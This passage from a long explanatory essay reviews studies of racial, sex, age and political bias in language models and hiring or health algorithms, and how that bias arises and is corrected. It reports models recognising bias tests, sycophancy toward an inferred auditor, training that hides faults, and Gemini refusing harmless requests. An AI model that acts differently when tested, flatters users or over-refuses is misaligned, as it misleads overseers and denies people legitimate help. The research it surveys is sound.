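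Even that comparison is shaky, because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, while the companies contacted 24%. The model's racial gap is much smaller than the companies' as a share of callbacks, but much larger as a share of rejections. The model rejected about 10% of Black-coded candidates and 8% of White-coded ones, so Black-coded candidates were about a quarter more likely to be rejected. At the companies, they were about 3% more likely to be rejected.

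The later models produced different results. In the table, "none" means a gap too small to distinguish from zero, and the last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which only one name got a yes.

| Model | Candidates called back | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | White +2.12 | men +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | none | women +5.80 | 9.5% |
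| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | Black +0.61 | women +1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | Black +3.01 | women +0.84 | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | Black +0.70 | women +0.41 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | none | women +0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | Black +0.37 | none | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | none | women +0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | Black +1.04 | women +2.12 | 9.2% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | Black +0.40 | no result | 6.9% |
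| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | Black +1.04 | women +0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | none | none | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | Black +0.67 | women +0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | Black +1.60 | women +0.67 | 5.9% |

Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black-coded names and four showed no clear gap. The gaps for Gemini and Grok could be due to chance, because they are small and the study tested fourteen models. No later model favoured White-coded names or men. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations and suspect that changes in post-training caused it. That is plausible, but their earlier generation consists of only one model.

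Twelve of the thirteen later models have a smaller race gap than the 2.1 points at the human employers, so a gap in the other direction usually counts as less bias if only its size matters. But preferring an applicant for having a Black-coded name is disparate treatment, as GPT-3.5-turbo's bias was, and Gao and colleagues say that neither direction is fair. Someone who thinks employers should make up for past discrimination might still welcome the reversal, though the applicants who benefit may not be the people whom a biased recruiter turned away.

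The models look more biased by sex than people do. The large companies had no average gap between men and women, but ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku is the best model to compare with human employers because it called back 25% of candidates, almost the same share as they did. It had no clear race gap, but it called back roughly 28% of women and 22% of men.

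The last column shows that GPT-oss-120b, which had no clear race gap on average, accepted one candidate and rejected the other in more than one pair in nine, even though both had the same record. The differences ran in both directions and almost cancelled out. This is close to what Kahneman calls noise, although the model's randomness was turned off. Some of it may have nothing to do with names, because a model can answer the same request differently even at that setting.

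### Why audits disagree

A preference can look much bigger when a model has to choose between two people. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a January 2026 report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado had 20 models pick one of two candidates for something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, or for something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each pair appeared twice, with the sexes swapped the second time, so neither sex had the better records. The models picked the woman in 56.4% of the favourable decisions. A general preference for women should also have spared them the unfavourable outcomes, but the models picked the woman in 48.7% of those decisions, close to half. Ethnicity had a tiny effect, which disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating each candidate's ethnicity but left the names in.

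That 56.4% to 43.6% split comes from forced choices, so it is not comparable with a callback gap of a percentage point or two. Suppose one candidate is clearly better in nine pairs out of ten, equally often the man or the woman, and the model always picks the woman in the tenth. Women then win 55% of the choices. In a yes-or-no test, both candidates in the close pair would usually get the same answer, so the preference would hardly show. Neither format gives the "true" bias, because employers make both kinds of decision. They have to choose between two finalists for one post, but they can judge each application separately when screening thousands.

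In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the name. They asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates, and allowed ties. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. On yes-or-no hiring decisions, the average gap was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap of even one point in either direction. Because this is an average, one of the five models could still favor a group.

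The models usually recognised the test, which might explain why they treated candidates equally. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under four names, the models ranked the four candidates equal every time. Asked later what the request had been for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties may just mean that the applications were the same. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by spreading the names evenly over stronger and weaker applications. Only 2% of answers then mentioned a bias test, and no group did reliably worse. With extra data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid. They could not rule out a penalty that large for loans or medical care.

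The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first-listed candidate did better in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings and won 57.2% of Rozado's favourable choices, a slightly bigger advantage than women had. Roy, Majumdar and Deb found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which of two candidates was stronger. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate was listed second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra usually picked the weaker candidate when that candidate was listed second. Shuffling the order turns this effect into random noise, but if an employer lists candidates alphabetically, it could become a bias against people with certain surnames.

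The same study gives a reason to distrust yes-or-no tests that find no bias. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. A screener that shortlists candidates despite missing qualifications may also shortlist them whatever their names, so equal results across names don't show good judgement. The researchers found no overall difference in scores between surnames associated with India's protected castes and other surnames. With names from five ethnic groups, they again found no clear differences for three of the models, but found 29 for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

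Results also depend on how the application signals the applicant's identity. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Telling a model that it was a senior expert with fairness training did not remove the gap.

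For GPT-4o-mini, differences in how the résumés described men and women mostly explain why these results seem to contradict the callback results. The model favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback test, but in the role of an ordinary recruiter it estimated $899 more for the male version of a résumé. The two versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller experiment, Keita and colleagues varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions raised GPT-4o-mini's estimate, but the male identity did not. For the other three models in that experiment, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in the ordinary recruiter role by 1.2% to 1.5% even when the descriptions were the same. Descriptions may well differ between real men's and women's résumés too. If so, a test that changes only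 the name will understate the gap between real men and women.

The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores for women, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores for candidates who were not white. In the test on women, the advertisements with tougher vocabulary also had titles like Regional Director, while the gentler ones had titles like Patient Care Coordinator, so the wording alone may not explain the lower scores. The researchers stated each candidate's race or sex outright and found that this label drove most of the effect. The models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the results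 may not apply to large ones.

Few of these studies gave people and models the same task. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) describes one that did, with more than 43,000 simulated decisions and about a thousand human participants. The decisions involved lending to a business owner, trusting a babysitter, rating a boss and donating to a charity's founder. People and models both favoured those who seemed competent and honest. But the models also changed the amounts they would lend or donate according to age, religion and sometimes sex when everything else was identical. The researchers found these biases more systematic than the human ones and sometimes stronger. The models often, but not always, favoured older people. This is the most direct evidence here against Altman's claim, but it concerns small acts of trust, and the biases differed between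 models, so it doesn't settle the question for hiring or for language models in general.

### When employers use similar models

If many employers use the same model, or models that make the same mistakes, an applicant can meet the same bias everywhere.

Take someone who applies to ten employers, each of which rejects half of all applicants. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a thousand. If all ten use one model that gives identical answers, the chance is one in two. Now add a second group, whom each employer rejects slightly more often (52%) or much more often (60%):

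| Each employer rejects | Average callbacks from ten applications | Rejected by all ten, independent decisions | Rejected by all ten, identical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.10% | 50% |
| 52% | 4.8 | 0.14% | 52% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 0.60% | 60% |

A two-point gap in callback rates leaves about 5 more people in every 10,000 without any callback if employers decide independently, and 200 more if their decisions are identical. Even a ten-point gap from human prejudice adds only about 50 if each employer decides separately. So a model with a small average gap can shut out more people than much stronger prejudice that varies between employers. The stronger prejudice still loses people more callbacks on average, one in every ten applications instead of one in fifty. Which harm is worse depends on how much it matters to get at least one callback.

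Real hiring lies between these extremes. Most of the companies in the 2022 experiment leaned the same way, if only slightly, so human prejudices are not independent. Different models also don't agree completely. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured how much ten models from ten developers agree. Each model chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not.

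About 1% of candidates would have counted as excluded if each of the ten models had decided by coin toss, and about half if all ten had always agreed. The models excluded 5.6% of candidates straight after pre-training and 17.3% after post-training. Most of the increase came from growing agreement about qualifications, and a candidate whom nine models reject for weaker qualifications has little reason to complain of bias.

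Some of it was bias, though, because the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between groups with the same qualifications. Age explained most of the difference, with a rate of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Post-training lowered the older candidates' chances in eight of the ten models, and by 3.6 points on average. The shifts for race and sex were smaller and came mostly from a few models. Audits that look only at race and sex would therefore miss the bias most common among these models.

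The 17.3% probably overstates how many people would get no callbacks in practice. All ten models compared the same two candidates for the same job, but a real applicant faces different rivals at each employer and can apply for other work. Bone and colleagues also used models small enough to run on a single chip. Their point about auditing still holds, because ten employers could each test their own model, find a gap of a point or two, and have no way of knowing that the other nine were turning away the same people.

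Human review might break the pattern if reviewers disagreed with the software often enough. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who screened candidates for 16 occupations with advice from simulated models with built-in racial preferences. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the advice favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. With severely biased advice, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice. Having a person approve each rejection is therefore weak protection, at least when that person sees the model's preference first.

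### How people judge the comparison

Public opinion on whether such software is fairer than people partly determines whether an employer or a government can bring it in, and that opinion shifts easily. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey that asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring, from an AI system and from human recruiters. Half of them, chosen at random, answered about the humans first, and they then judged the AI more favourably than people who had answered about the AI first. People who began with the AI also became more critical of human recruiters.

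Survey participants learned nothing new about any AI system. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns that people who want the public to accept AI may therefore dwell on human failings instead of showing that a particular system is fair. Altman drew the same contrast between people and AI when he spoke to the bankers. The contrast could make a credit-scoring model sound fairer to an audience that hasn't seen one tested.

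## How bias gets into a model, and what happens when developers correct it

Altman told the bankers that AIs are "dispassionate and unemotional". That is true of software, and it removes the bias that comes from a person's anger or dislike. But people still choose what a system predicts, which text it learns from and which of its answers count as good. Each of these choices can introduce bias, even if the people making them dislike nobody.

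### Choosing what to predict

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The software did not use race. Because need is hard to measure, the manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the theory that sicker people cost more.

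The researchers compared the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation where the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients included from each group were equally ill.

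The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including lack of transport or time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by them. The software correctly predicted that hospitals would spend less on these patients, so it gave them lower scores. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by arguing that a score meant the same thing for either race. Here, the same score meant about the same cost for either race, but Black patients with that score were sicker on average.

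A more accurate forecast of cost would not have helped. To find out what would, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data, again excluding race. They changed only the label, which is the outcome an algorithm learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
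|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, and all three algorithms predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high with one label as with another.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and changed nothing else. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

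The hospital's doctors could also correct the software's choices, because they saw the records of many patients with lower scores and could enrol them. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. An algorithm that picked the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. So in this case human review did much less to correct the bias than a better label would have.

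The same fault can arise wherever a convenient record is used in place of what people want to know. COMPAS relied on arrest records because nobody has a full record of crimes. Obermeyer and colleagues add that hiring algorithms often predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

### What a model learns from text

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 sentences about a nurse, the next pronoun is "she". The model predicts best on average if it gives "she" a 90% chance rather than treating both sexes as equally likely. To predict well, it therefore has to learn whatever associations the text contains.

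Some psychologists explain human prejudice in much the same way. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes implicit bias, which people show without intending to, as a product of statistical regularities in their surroundings rather than deep personal hostility. As support, it cites older, simpler language models that represented a word only by the words that tend to appear near it. After training on ordinary text, these models showed associations like those psychologists find when they test people. If this account is right, removing emotion would leave much human bias in place.

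A collection of text also gives most weight to the people who write the most, though nobody chose them to represent those who rarely write. Developers can filter the collection, but deciding what to filter also takes judgement. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three American advocacy groups, made a similar point when they opposed a proposed federal policy on AI accuracy. They argue that a language model represents patterns in language, not the truth about the world, and that every stage of its development involves human judgement. They were arguing against regulation, but their description of the technology is sound.

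Shibani Santurkar and others found in 2023 that models tended to lean further right straight after pre-training than after post-training. The web text used in pre-training is therefore a poor explanation for a chatbot's left-leaning politics, although it remains a good explanation for stereotypes.

### Raters and reward models

Raters can't judge every answer that a model produces during post-training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to give any answer a score that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores, *r*, into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

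$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

This last step can magnify a mild preference. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally helpful but differ in political tone, and raters choose tone A 60% of the time. By the formula, the reward model learns to score tone A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. A language model that only maximised its score would then use tone A every time. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model started with an even mix of the two tones, the best it can do under a penalty of weight β is

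$$\frac{P(\text{tone A})}{P(\text{tone B})} = \left(\frac{60}{40}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the model uses tone A 60% of the time, as the raters would. With β = 0.1, it uses tone A about 98% of the time. A modest majority among raters can thus lead the model to give nearly everyone the same kind of answer.

Altman therefore had reason to be nervous about raters. In the 2023 interview he said that choosing them was the part of the process OpenAI understood least. The company was still working out whom to select, how to verify that the sample was representative, and how to use different raters for different places. He joked that it clearly didn't want all of them to be students at elite American universities. Fridman thought such categories were a shallow guide and suggested looking for people who empathise well with others.

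Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock argue that even a broad cross-section of raters is likely to pass on the norms and biases of its society at the time. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote the passage.

Raters' opinions may not be the only source of political slant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three publicly available reward models built from people's preferences. Each of the 13,855 test pairs contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, and all three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

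The researchers then tried to take opinion out of the process. They trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using four collections that included school science and facts from Wikipedia. They trained three sizes of model on each collection, and eleven of the twelve resulting models still scored the left-leaning statements higher. Larger models usually leaned further left.

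Neither political content nor wording explained the lean well. At most about 2% of the material in the collections was political, and the lean remained after the researchers removed the political material they had found. To check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared some habit of wording, such as more use of "not", they used a very simple model based only on short runs of words. It showed a matching pattern for one collection but not for the other three.

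The experiment shows that a model can pick up a political slant from training data that nobody chose for political reasons. It doesn't show that the truth leans left, because the models preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty, and many of the pairs expressed values that no fact could settle. The left lean may have come from pre-training, since every reward model started from a pre-trained one. It may also have come partly from the test, because an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the statements and could have made the left-leaning ones more convincing. The models were also very small by current standards.

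### Passing the direct questions

Post-training can also make bias harder to see. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; revised version in *PNAS*, 2025) began with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. One standard test asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them, to see whether the model falls back on a stereotype. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that it had too little information.

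The researchers then adapted a test that psychologists use on people who sincerely say they have no prejudice. The human version measures how quickly someone pairs words with groups. A model's speed means little, so the researchers looked at the pairings themselves. They might give the model two names, Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words about weddings and offices, and ask it to write one of the names after each word. The score is

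$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{wedding words given to Julia}}{\text{all words given to Julia}} + \frac{\text{office words given to Ben}}{\text{all words given to Ben}} - 1$$

A complete split along stereotypical lines scores 1, an even mix scores 0 and a complete reversal scores −1. If Julia gets five of the seven wedding words and Ben gets five of the seven office words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

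Eight models, including GPT-4 and two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, took versions of this test for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average they showed the stereotype in 19 of the 21. In one example, GPT-4 had to write "white" or "black" after each of sixteen words, and it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

That example is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks, because "black" and "dark" have gloomy meanings in English unrelated to people, as in "a dark mood". The bias was smaller, though still present, when the researchers used African names instead of colour words. Sorting words also hurts nobody by itself, so Bai and colleagues added decisions that could draw on the same associations. A model would write short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then suggest which should apply for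 an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often suggested the white candidate for the executive job. Across the eight models, the decisions were also biased, but less strongly than the word pairings.

The contrast probably arises because developers train models on questions that are recognisably about prejudice, and a word puzzle doesn't look like one. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) also found little stereotyping in later models' direct answers but a good deal in their associations, including in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. All of these models are now old, and most of the newer ones that Gao and colleagues tested on job applications slightly favoured Black-coded names. But Gao's test had models judge one applicant at a time, while Bai's had them assign two people to two roles, and psychologists have found that such comparisons bring out implicit bias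 more readily.

### Which corrections last

The easiest way to correct bias is to give the model an instruction. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked to reconsider its answer. Having a model reason before it answers can also help, though *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that this reduces bias only in some cases.

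Anti-bias instructions work less well when a test resembles real work, as Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks showed for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). In simple tests, a sentence telling the model not to discriminate seemed to be enough. Then they added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, and the instructions did not reliably remove the gaps.

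Karvonen and Marks had more success inside the model. As a model reads a résumé, it holds its working state as long lists of numbers. By comparing the lists for texts that differ only in the person's race, researchers can find a direction, *v*, along which the lists differ. In outline, they then replace each list *h* with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + c\,v$$

where *v* has length 1 and *c* is one fixed value for all applicants. The edit leaves everything else in the list alone but makes every applicant look the same along the direction for race. It brought the gaps down to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them, with little loss of general ability.

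This is the best result for a language model among these methods, but it deals only with disparate treatment. The health software never used race, so erasing race from it would have changed nothing. An employer who rents a model from OpenAI or Google also can't make the edit, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. Internal changes can also mislead developers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and found that most of them seemed to hide it instead. Prejudice may not behave the same way, but the finding is a reason to test an edited model in situations its editors did not have in mind.

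Developers usually try to correct bias with more post-training. The best recent evidence on this approach comes from research on deception and other misconduct by models, not on social bias. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test it had failed. It did better on that test but no better on separate audits, and the researchers warned that such training makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Training on documents about the principles behind good conduct, and on stories of AIs that behave well, improved behaviour even in quite different situations. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, was more pessimistic about alignment training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that such training, which aims to make a model behave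 as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some corrections work beyond the cases they were developed on. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Existing tests measure these faults well. Political slant is a much harder target because people disagree about what an unslanted answer would be.

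### The Gemini images

A correction can also go too far. In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Users soon found that a request for German soldiers of 1943 could produce Black and Asian people in wartime German uniform. About three weeks after the launch, Google switched off pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the failure on Google's blog on 23 February and called the results embarrassing and wrong. Google had wanted to avoid known faults of image generators. It also wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. But the tuning that produced this range did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become much more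 cautious than Google intended, and it wrongly treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

This is the company's own account, and "tuning" is vague about what its engineers did. But the account fits the results, and Google was trying to solve a real problem. If most pictures of doctors in the training data show white men, a model that favours the likeliest picture can show white men almost every time, much as a language model can magnify the taste of its raters. A developer can reasonably choose more variety for a picture of an unnamed doctor, because it doesn't depict a particular person. A picture of the German army in 1943 should match the historical facts. Google's correction applied the same preference for variety to both, which made the pictures of the army historically false.

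### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, a *New York Times* article of December 2019, Sendhil Mullainathan compared the study of the health software, which he had worked on, with a matched-résumé test that he and Marianne Bertrand had published in 2004. The résumé test took months of covert work and showed that employers favoured white names, but it offered no obvious way to change recruiters' minds. The health study was a statistical exercise, and the team soon had a working prototype of the repair. Software can be slow to improve too, but in this case giving it a new label to predict cut the bias by 84%.

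Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the legal version of this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A recruiter who rejects a Black applicant can invent a respectable reason afterwards, or may not know the true one. To build an algorithm, someone has to specify the outcome it predicts, the facts it may use and the data it learns from, and an investigator can examine each of those decisions. Investigators can also rerun the finished algorithm with one fact changed to see, for example, whether a woman would have done better as a man, a test no court can run on a recruiter.

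This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks biased training data settles the matter, but it depends on access. The four authors say it holds only if rules require firms to keep the necessary records. Anyone who can query a system can test it for disparate treatment, as the matched-résumé studies did. Such a test would have missed the bias in the health software, which would have given two otherwise identical patients the same score whatever their race. To find that bias, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the scores, the data behind them and separate records of how ill the patients were, access they describe as rare. They then needed the manufacturer's help to fix it.

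Language models are harder to investigate. Outsiders can ask ChatGPT any number of questions, but they can't see most of the text it learned from or the choices its raters made, and OpenAI can change the model after an audit. Even with full access, correcting a bias would not be simple. The manufacturer of the health software had one label to replace, but a slanted answer about immigration may result from a combination of the text, the raters and the instructions.

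Developers can add bias to a model just as easily. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents about how they should behave, after pre-training but before the usual post-training. Two models given identical post-training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Cruder methods also work. xAI has shifted the political answers of its chatbot Grok by rewriting a few lines of its system prompt. The edit that Karvonen and Marks used to equalize applicants along the direction for race could instead triple the difference between them. The two edits would take about the same work, and an outsider without access to the model's internal numbers could tell them apart only by testing how the model treats people.

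## How political slant in chatbots is measured

A matched-résumé test has a known right answer, because equal records should get equal replies. Few political positions can be matched this way. The cases for abolishing and keeping the death penalty rest on different arguments and evidence, and nobody can say exactly what treating them equally would look like. Researchers have tried four other approaches. They ask a model for its opinions, ask it to help both sides, grade its replies to loaded questions, or have people of different parties judge what it wrote. A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on another.

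### Opinion questionnaires

The oldest method is to give the model a survey. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and others asked several language models questions from Pew Research Center polls and compared the models' answers with those of real Americans. Santurkar said some models "simply express the dominant viewpoint of certain groups", according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*. Leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public.

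To score a question, researchers compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread among supporters of each party. If the question has *k* options in a natural order, the distance between the two spreads is

$$W = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(i)-F_{\text{group}}(i)\right|$$

where *F*(*i*) is the share of answers at option *i* or earlier. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Democrats split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, Republicans split the opposite way, and the model splits 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. The model's distance from the Democrats is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3, or 0.17, and its distance from the Republicans is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.5. The question therefore counts as one where the model is closer to Democrats. That count hides the fact that the model is more one-sided than the Democrats are.

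Paul Röttger and others objected in 2024 that such tests force the model to pick an option, and that its answers change when it can reply freely. The research studio Convovo ran a test of this kind, telling two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that the researchers had used its developer interface, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

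OpenAI has a point. In the last days before the vote, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the election. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Chatbots also mostly avoided recommending a party ahead of Spain's general election, although Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). Requiring a model to name one candidate can turn a slight lean into nearly unanimous results, as with forced choices between job applicants. The Convovo result is still evidence that the two models lean in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how strongly either lean affects an ordinary answer.

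Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models 300 versions of the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. Most models' average scores were in the libertarian left, but changing the phrasing of the instructions, the language or the answer format shifted the results significantly.

The identity of the person asking can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass and two sets of Pew questions. All six leaned left on all three. The researchers then repeated the 500 Pew poll questions that most divide the parties and added a sentence about who was asking:

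| The person asking claims to be | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When a question didn't identify the person asking, the models seem to have guessed who it was. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them who the person probably was, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what answer that person wanted to hear, 75% of the replies named the option that Democrats favour. They conclude that questionnaires partly measure sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

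The researchers probably found some sycophancy, but it is hard to say how much of the original lean it explains. A model with a real left lean and a habit of deferring to users who say they are Republican would produce much the same results. The researchers note that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right for a Republican, which they take as a sign that the models were accommodating the user. But if all six models end up in roughly the same place, those that started further away must move further, which accounts for some of the pattern.

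Few users state their party before asking a question, but ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations. In the midterm audit, participants asked each question twice with this memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans) and were not told which were personalised. Memory moved the answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small fraction of one point. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls its figures preliminary. It found no substantial difference in tone or sources and suspects that the shift came from what the answers emphasised.

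Some researchers measure slant by comparing models with real political parties. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, have models vote on motions that parliaments have already decided, then place the models and the parties on the same map. Researchers in Sweden instead had six models produce about 148,000 texts on 107 issues from the 2026 election, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, while Grok deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender.

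A moderate average score can be misleading. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters. It finds that the models' small overall lean results from extreme views on particular topics that offset one another. A model that is far left on one issue and far right on another has a moderate average, but someone who asks about only one of those issues gets an extreme answer.

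### Requests from opposite sides

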